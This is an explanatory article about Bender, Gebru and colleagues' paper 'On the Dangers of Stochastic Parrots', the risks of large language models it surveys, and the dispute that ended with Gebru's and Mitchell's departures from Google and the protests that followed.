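# "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

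## The paper and the language models it warned about

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is a research paper about the costs and risks of building ever larger language models, the kind of program that now runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Seven people wrote it in about four weeks in the autumn of 2020. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, co-led the Ethical AI team at Google, which was building such models and already using one in its search engine. Managers there objected to the draft, and by early December Gebru was no longer at the company. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The paper appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

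Developers train a language model to predict text. In training, the model receives a passage with either the next word or a word in the middle missing, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the gap. Software then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to calculate probabilities, to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, the software adds one of the likelier ones, and the model predicts again.

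Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were using them in speech recognition and translation systems. Those models predicted each word from the words before it, usually five or fewer. The Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, takes in far longer stretches of text. Unlike earlier designs, it kept improving as developers made it bigger.

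### The authors and the autumn of 2020

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer and worked on audio circuits at Apple before she turned to computer vision at Stanford. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traces part of her later work to that first job. Apple's engineers studied a standard data sheet for every component they considered using. People who built AI systems had nothing comparable for their data, so Gebru and several collaborators proposed an equivalent called Datasheets for Datasets. Mitchell, who had assembled Google's Ethical AI team, persuaded Gebru to join in 2018 by offering to lead it with her. Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student.

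The paper began with a private Twitter message on 8 September 2020, when Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models or could recommend something. "Sorry, I haven't!" Bender replied, according to KVIA's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a CNN story that drew on the messages. Within minutes Bender sent some ideas, including the models' carbon footprint and the hype about machines that understand. Gebru answered that she was trying to get Google to consider such questions. Simonite reports that 40 Google employees met that same month to discuss the technology's future, and that nobody had invited Gebru's team.

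Bender proposed that they write a paper together. According to her timeline in *When the media comes calling* (Bender, 2022), the outline was ready on 10 September, and the Google researchers Mitchell, Ben Hutchinson, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Mark Díaz had joined by 15 September. They submitted the paper to FAccT on 7 October, after it had passed Google's internal publication review. They also sent the draft to more than 30 other researchers, including many they expected it to annoy.

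The published version names only four authors. In November Google told its employees to retract the paper or take their names off it, and that order still applied when the final text was submitted on 24 January 2021. Gebru, who was no longer at Google, is listed under Black in AI, a group she had co-founded. Mitchell was still a Google employee and appears under the obvious pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether". Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and Díaz are not listed. According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, and an employer required some of them to remove their names.

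### How fast the models were growing

A race to build larger language models prompted the paper. Bender and colleagues list twelve models from 2019 to 2021 by number of parameters and amount of training text. The selection below also compares each with BERT, the Google model that by then helped answer nearly all English search queries.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Parameters, relative to BERT | Text, relative to BERT |
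|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 340 million | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| RoBERTa (Facebook) | 355 million | 161 GB | 1 | 10 |
| MegatronLM (NVIDIA) | 8.3 billion | 174 GB | 24 | 11 |
| T-NLG (Microsoft) | 17 billion | 174 GB | 50 | 11 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 570 GB | 515 | 36 |
| Switch-C (Google) | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB | about 4,600 | 47 |

From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count rose about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text 47-fold. The parameter ratio somewhat overstates the growth, because Switch-C uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one word. The amount of text matters more for what follows. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 on almost half a trillion, far more than any team of people could read.

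In her talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender described *Stochastic Parrots* as a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments. Its figures come from other people's studies, and each is only as reliable as the study it came from. The draft listed 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), and the published version lists 158. Google complained that the draft, despite its many references, left out newer work on efficiency and bias.

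Some readers also complained that the paper covered the risks of language models and ignored the benefits. Bender replied, in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, that most work on these models covered only the benefits, and that nobody can weigh the two for a language model in general because the balance depends on what someone uses it for. That is a fair defence of a survey of risks, but it also means that the paper cannot show that the risks outweigh the benefits.

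### What training costs, and who pays

The most widely repeated figure is 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the estimated emissions of one training procedure and about 57 times the roughly 5 tonnes an average person emits in a year. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) published the estimate in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). They sampled the power that processors drew while training several models, multiplied it by the training times their developers had published, added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads, and converted the result to emissions at the average American rate.

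By this method, one ordinary training run of a large Transformer produced an estimated 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. The figure of 284 tonnes, or 626,155 pounds, is for a neural architecture search, in which software trains and compares many candidate designs to find a better one. The search ran for 979 million training steps, compared with 300,000 for an ordinary run, so Strubell and colleagues in effect counted it as about 3,260 ordinary runs. Bender and colleagues mention the search, but a hurried reader could easily mistake their figure for the emissions from training one model. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), the estimate was also too high, by a factor of 18.7 for an average organisation and 88 for Google.

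Bender and colleagues also leave out a detail from their source when they write that training BERT once takes as much energy as a trans-American flight. The source gives 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide for BERT and 1,984 for a single passenger flying between New York and San Francisco, so the comparison is with one passenger's share of a flight's emissions.

The architecture search cost about $150,000 in computing and raised the score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 point on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. Costs like that exclude university groups without the money and people working on languages in which little text exists. Strubell and colleagues had already asked governments to pay for shared computing centres, and Bender and colleagues repeat the request.

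"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" adds its own argument about who bears the harm. Climate change reaches the poorest first, while the models mostly serve people who can afford a smart speaker and speak a variety of English that it recognises. The paper questions whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, or the 800,000 people in Sudan whom floods had just hit, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds such models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

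Whatever the size of the emissions, the people harmed by them would not be the same people who benefit from the models. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that environmental impact should be the first consideration for models this large, and the case for ranking it first does depend on the size of the emissions. The paper adds that running a widely used model may use far more energy over time than training it did, a caveat that has held up well.

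### Whose words the models learn from

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web leaves some people out. They follow text from the person who writes it to the finished dataset and describe how some people are excluded at every stage.

The first factor is internet access, since internet users are younger than the general population and more likely to live in rich countries. The users of the sites that matter most for training data are a narrower group still. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls.

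Moderation also affects who stays on a platform. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a study that documents cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed active. People who leave for friendlier sites also tend to be missing from the data, because crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, find pages by following links. Older people in Britain and the United States, for example, have blogged at length about age discrimination, but few other sites link to their blogs.

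Filtering removes more. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the web pages that most resembled Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. The dataset behind Switch-C leaves out any page containing a word from a list of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of the words are about sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The filter removes pornography and some hate speech, but because the list includes "twink", a word gay men use among themselves, it also removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

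Each of these steps is well supported as a source of skew. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" goes further and concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. That may well be right, but it is an inference, because the paper gives no direct count of such views. A survey of who uses Reddit doesn't measure what is on the pages Reddit links to, and the bad-words list removes some of the worst material as well as other text.

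"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns of "value-lock". Social movements work partly by changing language, but a model whose training text stops at a certain date keeps the older usage. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings faster and more fully, and went back to write up earlier ones. A model trained before then has the thinner record. Retraining the largest models often enough to keep up looked too expensive even for large corporations, and further training on a small, well-chosen set of texts would need people to choose them. Movements that the press ignores may never enter the data.

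Testing for bias after training a model on everything can reveal many problems, but not all of them. Tests had shown that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and that models of the GPT family produced toxic sentences from harmless prompts. Researchers had also found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums banned by Reddit in GPT-2's training data. But auditors find only what they think to look for, and most started from categories that American law protects, such as race and gender. They often relied on automatic scoring tools, which can themselves be biased. One popular toxicity detector rated sentences as more toxic merely because they mentioned a marginalised group. There also isn't always an agreed standard to score against. Men and women, for example, differ over what counts as sexual harassment online.

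The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that nobody documented at the start and that has grown too large to document later. It recommends that a team budget for documentation when planning a dataset and collect only as much text as that budget covers. This gives a practical answer to the title's question, since any dataset larger than that is too big. However, Bender said in Lynch's interview with her, also titled *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2022), that no dataset or model is completely unbiased. She added that people building a system for one community and one purpose can at least ask what could go wrong there.

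### Beating the tests

The third harm is to research. BERT set records on several tests designed to measure language understanding or common sense, and many researchers turned their attention to it. About 26 per cent of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cite BERT. Researchers built new tests and larger models beat those too, but Bender and colleagues doubt that this work brought machines closer to understanding language. Researchers could have spent the same years on methods that try to capture meaning, or on methods that work with small, well-kept datasets and so with many more languages.

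"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives two very different reasons for the doubt. One is experimental. Other researchers had found tests in which the right answers contained accidental clues, and when they removed the clues, the high scores disappeared. This shows that a high score can come from a shortcut, but not that every high score does.

The other reason is theoretical and supports the general claim. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a language pairs form, the words themselves, with meaning, what speakers use the words to convey. Because training data contains only form, they argued, a system trained on it has no access to meaning, however much data there is. If so, scale cannot help. The case that the effort is wasted would be much weaker without this argument, which researchers have disputed ever since.

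### The parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a passage about both language models and their readers. When people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows, believes and intends, and uses this to work out what the other means. They do the same when reading a book by a stranger, and they do it automatically, even when a program produced the text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of GPT-3, which responded to a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group with a long, fluent biography of the group's leader. A reader naturally takes it as somebody's account of a man's life. According to the paper, the model has no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or of the reader, so the coherence comes from the person reading.

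"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that a language model strings together word forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender put it more bluntly to UW News: "There's no there there" (*Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks*, 2021).

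The harms arise because readers readily assume that fluent text has an author. The most common harm is stereotyping. The bias can be subtle, as in "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, or "tantrum" for a woman's account of sexism, or it can be as overt as a slur. Such text hurts the people it describes, confirms other readers' prejudices, and goes back onto the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. If the model is a hidden part of a system that sorts documents or expands search queries, the people it affects may never know.

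Other harms come from deliberate misuse. The researchers McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could easily fill a recruiting forum with such posts, so that newcomers would think many people there shared their views. Mistranslation can cause harm without anyone intending it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. Attackers can also prompt very large models to reveal personal information from their training data, because the models fit that data so closely. The study the paper cites found larger models easier to attack than smaller ones.

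These cases are not equally strong as evidence about large language models. The arrest happened, but it was over a mistranslated two-word greeting, the year before BERT came out. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that longer and smoother output would hide such errors better. The data leak is an experimental result, and it would be a problem even if no reader ever mistook a machine for a person. The recruiting forum was hypothetical. In most of the cases, the paper argues, synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation answering for whether it is true.

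### What the authors recommended

Bender and colleagues ask researchers to plan before building language models, but do not call for a ban. They want researchers to weigh the energy and money required beforehand, report both, and judge a model by its efficiency as well as its score. They say developers should choose data for the task and document why they chose it, what the model is suited for and whom its errors might hurt. They also want researchers to put less effort into leaderboards and more into understanding how models work.

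"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends two borrowed methods for planning. In a pre-mortem, which comes from business, a team imagines that its project has already failed and works backwards to the causes. Value sensitive design provides techniques for identifying everyone a system will affect, including people who never use it, and designing around what they care about. The paper argues that both must come early, because people already committed to a project seldom change course when evidence of harm turns up. It is strictest about systems that believably imitate human beings. It calls these "a bright line in ethical AI development", meaning that developers must understand the effects on society before going ahead.

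They also address an awkward objection. Large models had improved speech recognition, and so the automatic captions that can help deaf and hard of hearing people, which means that moving away from large models might hurt some of the people the paper is meant to protect. They first answer that the largest models were too slow for live captioning anyway, that there are other ways to improve speech recognition, and that most languages will never have terabytes of text to train on. They add that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones. This answers the point about captions better than the general objection, because it assumes that each benefit of large models can be achieved another way.

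Their second answer allows that there may be none. In that case a large language model is a dual-use technology, one that can serve good or bad ends, and the task is to keep using it for speech recognition while limiting the harm from the text it generates. They suggest starting with regulation and a watermark that would make machine-written text detectable.

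## The dispute at Google and Gebru's departure, autumn 2020

When Gebru wrote to Bender in September 2020, she had been at Google for two years and was one of the best-known researchers on bias in AI. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab had published Gender Shades, a test of commercial services that guess the gender of a face in a photograph. The services were almost always right about white men but wrong about dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried. One of the services belonged to Microsoft, where Gebru then worked. Simonite reports that she had given her managers little warning of the study, but a product manager only asked her some questions, and her lab put the press coverage on its homepage.

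At Google, Gebru and Mitchell helped invent model cards, short standard descriptions of where a model works well and where it tends to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. Their team also got Gmail to stop suggesting replies with gendered pronouns, after noticing that it defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. According to VentureBeat, Google was still featuring Gebru in its promotional material in May 2020.

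Gebru was in conflict with managers almost from the start. Two months after arriving, she joined a worldwide staff walkout over Google's treatment of women, and then wrote to an internal mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior posts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, called her to a meeting with human resources. Gebru and Mitchell told him that Google had held Mitchell back and had hired a less experienced man above Gebru. Google then promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors.

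Another dispute began after Gebru and a colleague warned Dean about a male researcher previously accused of sexual harassment. The man's lawyers later accused both women of defaming him, and Google's lawyers told the women to find their own. Google has said that it began investigating the man as soon as it received reports.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that when she was about to become a manager, senior people had her own manager, Samy Bengio, pass on a question: "Does she know that she can get fired for things?" Others who had become managers at her level told her they hadn't been asked this. Some colleagues found her hard to work with. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", citing an argument in the summer of 2020. Gebru had replied to an enthusiastic post about a new text generator with a warning about racist and sexist output,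 and then criticised people for ignoring it. She agrees that the argument became heated but thinks it did some good.

### From approval to the order to retract

In October Google's managers seemed to welcome the paper. Dean suggested in Gebru's annual review that she help other teams bring their language software into line with Google's AI principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that the subject was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, an engineering executive, asked for a copy. According to Vice, Gebru sent the paper for internal review on 7 October and it was approved the next day. Bender's timeline dates its submission to FAccT to 7 October, a day before the approval Vice reports.

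The dispute began on Thursday 19 November, when a meeting for 4.30 that afternoon appeared in Gebru's calendar at about two. Nobody would tell her what it was about. On the call Megan Kacholia, a vice president and Bengio's manager, told her to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that a group of product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable.

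Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the objections were that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and the document stated that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. It included no specific edits.

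Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply. She called it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", because she still didn't know whose feedback it was. She sent it on 27 November and asked for "further conversation rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after she had had time to prepare her team.

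The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab her team belonged to. Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Colleagues had been drafting a document about how few women the organisation had hired that year, about 14 per cent of hires. Gebru told them to stop writing such documents because managers faced no consequences for ignoring them. She wrote that Bengio had hired 39 per cent women and had "zero incentive" to do it. She then described the retraction order, called it "silencing in the most fundamental way possible", and advised her readers to seek outside pressure, for example from Congress.

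The next evening, Gebru was on a road trip in Austin, Texas, when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned. Google had cut off her work account. She found a message from Kacholia in her personal inbox and posted it on Twitter. Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduces it. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to "#1 and #2" of the conditions, respected Gebru's decision to leave "as a result", and was accepting her resignation. She moved the end of Gebru's employment to that same day because, she wrote, parts of the email to the list showed behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

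### Whether she resigned

Gebru and Google largely agree that she offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and neither account gives a date. Her email to Kacholia was still unpublished when DatacenterDynamics covered the story, so this rests on what each side said about it. Gebru tweeted that she had set out conditions and added, "if not then I can work on a last date", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Dean told staff on 3 December that if her conditions were not met, "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru told Bloomberg the same day that she had said she would plan to resign after a transition period.

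Gebru and Google dispute whether her departure was a resignation. Gebru says she had only asked for conditions and had told Google she would respond after her holiday. In an interview with NPR (2020), she used a word from her team, "resignate", which means announcing that someone has resigned when they haven't. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation. Google's position is that she had said what would make her leave, and that it then declined to prevent her departure.

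Google's position reasonably explains why Gebru would have left eventually, but not why she left on 2 December. Google chose that date without discussing it with her, and Kacholia cited Gebru's conduct as the reason. Most people would call that a dismissal, even though Gebru had herself raised the possibility of leaving.

Vice adds that under California law, a worker who gives notice and a leaving date is fired if her employer ends the job immediately. The rule as Vice describes it would help Gebru but does not fit her case exactly, because she had offered to agree on a date but had not yet given one.

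Dean left the stated reason for Gebru's immediate exit out of his email to staff, which Platformer also published. He did mention her email to the list and regretted that she had told hundreds of people "to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That description is broader than what Gebru wrote. She told people to stop writing documents and called mentoring schemes and hiring targets useless without accountability, but she also urged readers to keep pushing for change by other means.

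### Whether the review was normal

Dean's procedural complaint was that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks. Instead of waiting for comments, he wrote, "it was approved for submission and submitted". He therefore accepted that the paper had been approved, but objected that the approval came too early. Gebru told Bloomberg that her manager had approved it.

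Gebru's defence was that she had consulted widely. She had chosen the 30 or more readers of the draft to include people who build large language models, people who use them, specialists in bias, and people likely to disagree. She had also told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it. In the email, she wrote that she had been waiting two months for the policy staff's comments, and that they had asked only for updates in that time. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, took her to mean that she had told them about the paper at least two months before the submission deadline. That can't be right, because she and Bender had the idea only a month before the deadline.

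This does not answer the point about the two-week rule, because outside readers do not replace a company's own review. Google employees answered it in a letter, citing figures from the internal review system. According to Vice, they found that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. Gebru's supporters compiled the figures, and Vice does not give the number of papers behind them. If the figures are roughly right, Google rarely enforced the rule, and lateness alone would not have set this paper apart.

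The second review, in November, looks more unusual. Dean called it part of "our regular process" and said a team from several departments had judged that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to MIT Technology Review, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Other Google researchers told Simonite that managers often objected to papers on AI, but authors could usually work through the objections.

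Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin found examples of interference from that December. Google's reviewers had researchers soften a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in one paper. Another paper, on AI systems that reveal personal data, took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. The interference was heavy, but those researchers could at least argue with their reviewers, while Gebru had a document read aloud to her and was given a deadline. Google told Simonite that managers feared she would share their feedback around the company.

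Dean's two scientific objections were that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research showing "much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. In the version he posted online, he called these "important gaps" that made Google uncomfortable having its name on the paper, according to SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’*. MIT Technology Review, which had a copy of the draft, found that it cited several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, but said they were not enough. Dean may have been right about the bias research, because measuring bias is not the same as reducing it.

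Either gap would have been easy to fix. Bender said she was open to adding references, and FAccT's reviewers had not yet assessed the paper. Gebru had asked Kacholia whether Google wanted her to add or remove a section, but got no answer. Dean's objections also differ from the ones Gebru noted on Thanksgiving Day, which were about tone and Google's products. The two lists may well overlap, but only Dean's is public.

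### The draft and its authors

The published acknowledgments show that seven people wrote the draft. Simonite also counted seven, five at Google and two at the University of Washington. Bloomberg's count of Gebru and six others, four of them at Google, matches this, and Dean's mention of "four fellow Googlers" and some outside collaborators is consistent with it. NPR, as quoted by Heavy, reported only three co-authors besides Gebru.

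Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to publish the draft, so most of what is known about the changes comes from reporters who had copies. The draft was 12 pages long, according to Desmond (2020), in *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru*. The published version takes up 14 pages of the conference proceedings, according to the citation in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, and has 30 more references and three fewer named authors. The argument seems to have changed little, since the draft already raised the same main risks and gave the example of the Palestinian man's arrest. In December Gebru said that she still wanted to work through the comments from the 30 readers before releasing the paper. Some of the new references may come from those comments, and some may have been added in response to Dean.

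### What each side inferred about motive

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision on the paper. The documents do not show who first complained about the paper, or why.

Gebru suspected that Google had a financial motive. "I realize how much large language models are worth to you now", she tweeted at Dean on the night she left. Search, which already relied on BERT, had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter, according to Vice. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. The objections Gebru noted down on Thanksgiving Day also suggest a commercial motive, since they defended Google's own products. But if Google was trying to protect its business, it had gained little by November, because the paper relied on published studies and dozens of outsiders had read it. Julien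 Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft, found it hard to see "what could trigger an uproar in any lab".

Other people at Google suspected that teams closer to the product groups resented the Ethical AI team for writing about their subject. Gebru also believed that Google wanted to warn other employees not to speak up about race and sex discrimination. That is plausible, because her email to the list was the only reason Kacholia gave for ending her employment that day. The email could equally support Google's view that a manager had told staff to give up on company programmes.

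A wish to suppress the paper cannot fully explain Gebru's departure. She had offered to take her name off it in return for information about the review, but Google chose to part with her rather than agree. Two weeks later she told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper" and that she was still trying to work out what had happened.

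## Protest, Mitchell's firing and the founding of DAIR

### The open letter and Pichai's memo

Gebru's supporters published an open letter within days of her departure, calling it retaliation and "unprecedented research censorship". By the end of that week more than 1,200 Google employees had signed, according to the Associated Press (2020). The count eventually reached 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 people outside the company. The student group No Tech For Tyrants quoted those figures in *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, which asked students to refuse jobs at Google. Nearly all of the employees who signed had done so by mid-December. They made up about 2 per cent of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

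The signatories wanted Dean, Kacholia and anyone else involved in rejecting the paper to explain the process to the Ethical AI team. They also wanted Google to explain the decision to the public and to commit to academic freedom, with clear guidelines on how it reviewed research. They did not ask Google to take Gebru back.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote to all staff on 9 December. He apologised that the episode had "led some in our community to question their place at Google" and promised a review. He wrote that "a prominent Black, female leader with immense talent left Google unhappily", avoiding both "fired" and "resigned", as NDTV (2020) pointed out.

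Gebru took this as an apology for "how it played out" and not for what Google had done to her. She also objected to the memo's mention of "de-escalation strategies", which she thought painted her as an "angry Black woman", according to SheThePeople (2020). Ifeoma Ozoma, who had left Pinterest after raising complaints of her own, told Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) that, with the names changed, the memo was "the same almost word for word" as one Pinterest had sent about her. Pichai did apologise for the effect on staff and not for the decision, but he had only just promised a review, and admitting fault would have prejudged it.

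A week later the Ethical AI team sent Pichai its own demands through Alex Hanna, one of its members. The team asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior job than her old one and to remove Kacholia from the team's management chain, accusing Kacholia of leaving Gebru's manager, Bengio, out of the decision to fire Gebru. It also wanted apologies from Kacholia and Dean, and the freedom to "contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas", as Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. According to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020), the team also demanded that Google stop calling the departure a resignation and not punish anyone who had supported Gebru.

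Gebru also had critics inside Google, but those who spoke to Simonite did so anonymously. The researcher who called her behaviour far outside the norm said some colleagues avoided her, or certain technical subjects, because they were afraid of being drawn into arguments about race and gender. Others thought her behaviour didn't suit a corporate researcher but still found Google's response ham-handed. It is hard to tell how common these views were. They are also compatible with much of the open letter, because a difficult colleague can still have a legitimate complaint about how managers handled her paper.

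### Congress and the conference

Nine Democrats in Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Pichai on 16 December. They asked how he planned to review Gebru's firing and what Google's policies were for publishing research (Dastin and Dave, 2020, *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*). Mitchell had warned executives about this kind of scrutiny while trying to save the paper, telling them that publishing it would support Google's case that it could police itself.

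In June 2021 five Democratic senators cited Gebru's case when they asked Google for a racial equity audit, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*. Clarke and nine other House members sent a companion letter, but none of these letters could compel Google to act.

Google was a sponsor of FAccT, the conference that was about to publish the paper. In early March 2021, soon after Google fired Mitchell, FAccT's executive committee suspended the sponsorship for that year. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers responsible for sponsors, told VentureBeat that keeping Google "would not be in the best interests of the community". The organisers were hardly neutral, since Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs. The suspension did not cover Google's sister company DeepMind, which was also a sponsor.

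*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that the problem went well beyond Google. Its main example is an audit of Pymetrics's hiring software, published at the same 2021 conference as "Stochastic Parrots". Pymetrics helped to fund the audit and set its criteria. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues wanted FAccT to adopt medicine's stricter methods for managing conflicts of interest.

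Some academics turned down Google funding. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario had applied for a Google grant in December 2020, when he saw the Ethical AI team as a strong example of what corporate researchers could do. He declined the $60,000 in protest at how Google had treated the team.

### Mitchell's firing

Everyone agrees that Google fired Mitchell. The dispute is about why.

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's departure. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept on incidents of alleged discrimination. On 20 January 2021 Google said that it had suspended her and that she had triggered an internal security system. She had also been criticising the company openly. That month, after Pichai met leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that a company with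 a record of alienating Black women could try to undo the damage or try to find "more Black people to like" it.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. It told Axios that it had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies", including the taking of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

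Mitchell announced, "I'm fired." A minute earlier, she had written that Gebru's firing "created a domino effect of trauma" for the team and that she believed Google was increasingly punishing them for it, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Her lawyers later said Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

The two accounts may well describe the same files. Notes on discrimination at work would almost certainly name colleagues, and a security team could reasonably class the notes as other employees' private data. But Google also mentioned business documents without identifying them, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was. Many companies would dismiss someone for copying confidential files, whatever her reasons, but an employee who expects to have to prove discrimination has reason to keep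 copies where her employer can't delete them.

### Resignations and the review of "sensitive topics"

David Baker, an engineering director, resigned after 16 years at Google. Daws (2021) reported that Baker wrote that Gebru's exit had "extinguished" his wish to stay. Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, also left, saying Google had crossed a "personal red line" he had written down. Bengio resigned that spring after 14 years and joined Apple.

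Researchers who stayed were worried about their own papers. Shortly before Christmas 2020, Dave and Dastin had revealed in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that Google had an extra stage of review for "sensitive topics", on top of its usual check for things like trade secrets. Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on listed subjects, which included face analysis, categorising people by race or gender, China, the oil industry, and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study of recommendation software, but added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges.

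Three employees said the policy began in June 2020, five months before Kacholia told Gebru to retract her paper. Their account gives some support to Dean's statement that the paper had gone through a regular process, because an extra review existed by then and covered topics including bias in Google's products. It also supports Gebru's complaint, because the process let managers object to a paper for reasons other than its quality.

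Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, objected after company lawyers changed another paper on large language models. In a long internal email, he compared their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". He said the lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology.

### What Google changed

Google announced its response in February 2021, just before it fired Mitchell. Marian Croak, the executive who had asked to read Gebru's draft, took charge of about 100 engineers in ten teams working on responsible AI, including the Ethical AI team. Dean told staff that the review of Gebru's departure was over and described some new policies. The company met few of the protesters' demands in full.

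| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Offer Gebru a more senior job | Google did not do so |
| Take Kacholia out of the team's management chain | Met in effect, when Croak took over the team |
| Apologise to Gebru | Dean was sorry that Google had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity", but did not apologise for the decision |
| Explain publicly who rejected the paper and why | Not met; in June 2021 Simonite still found it unclear |
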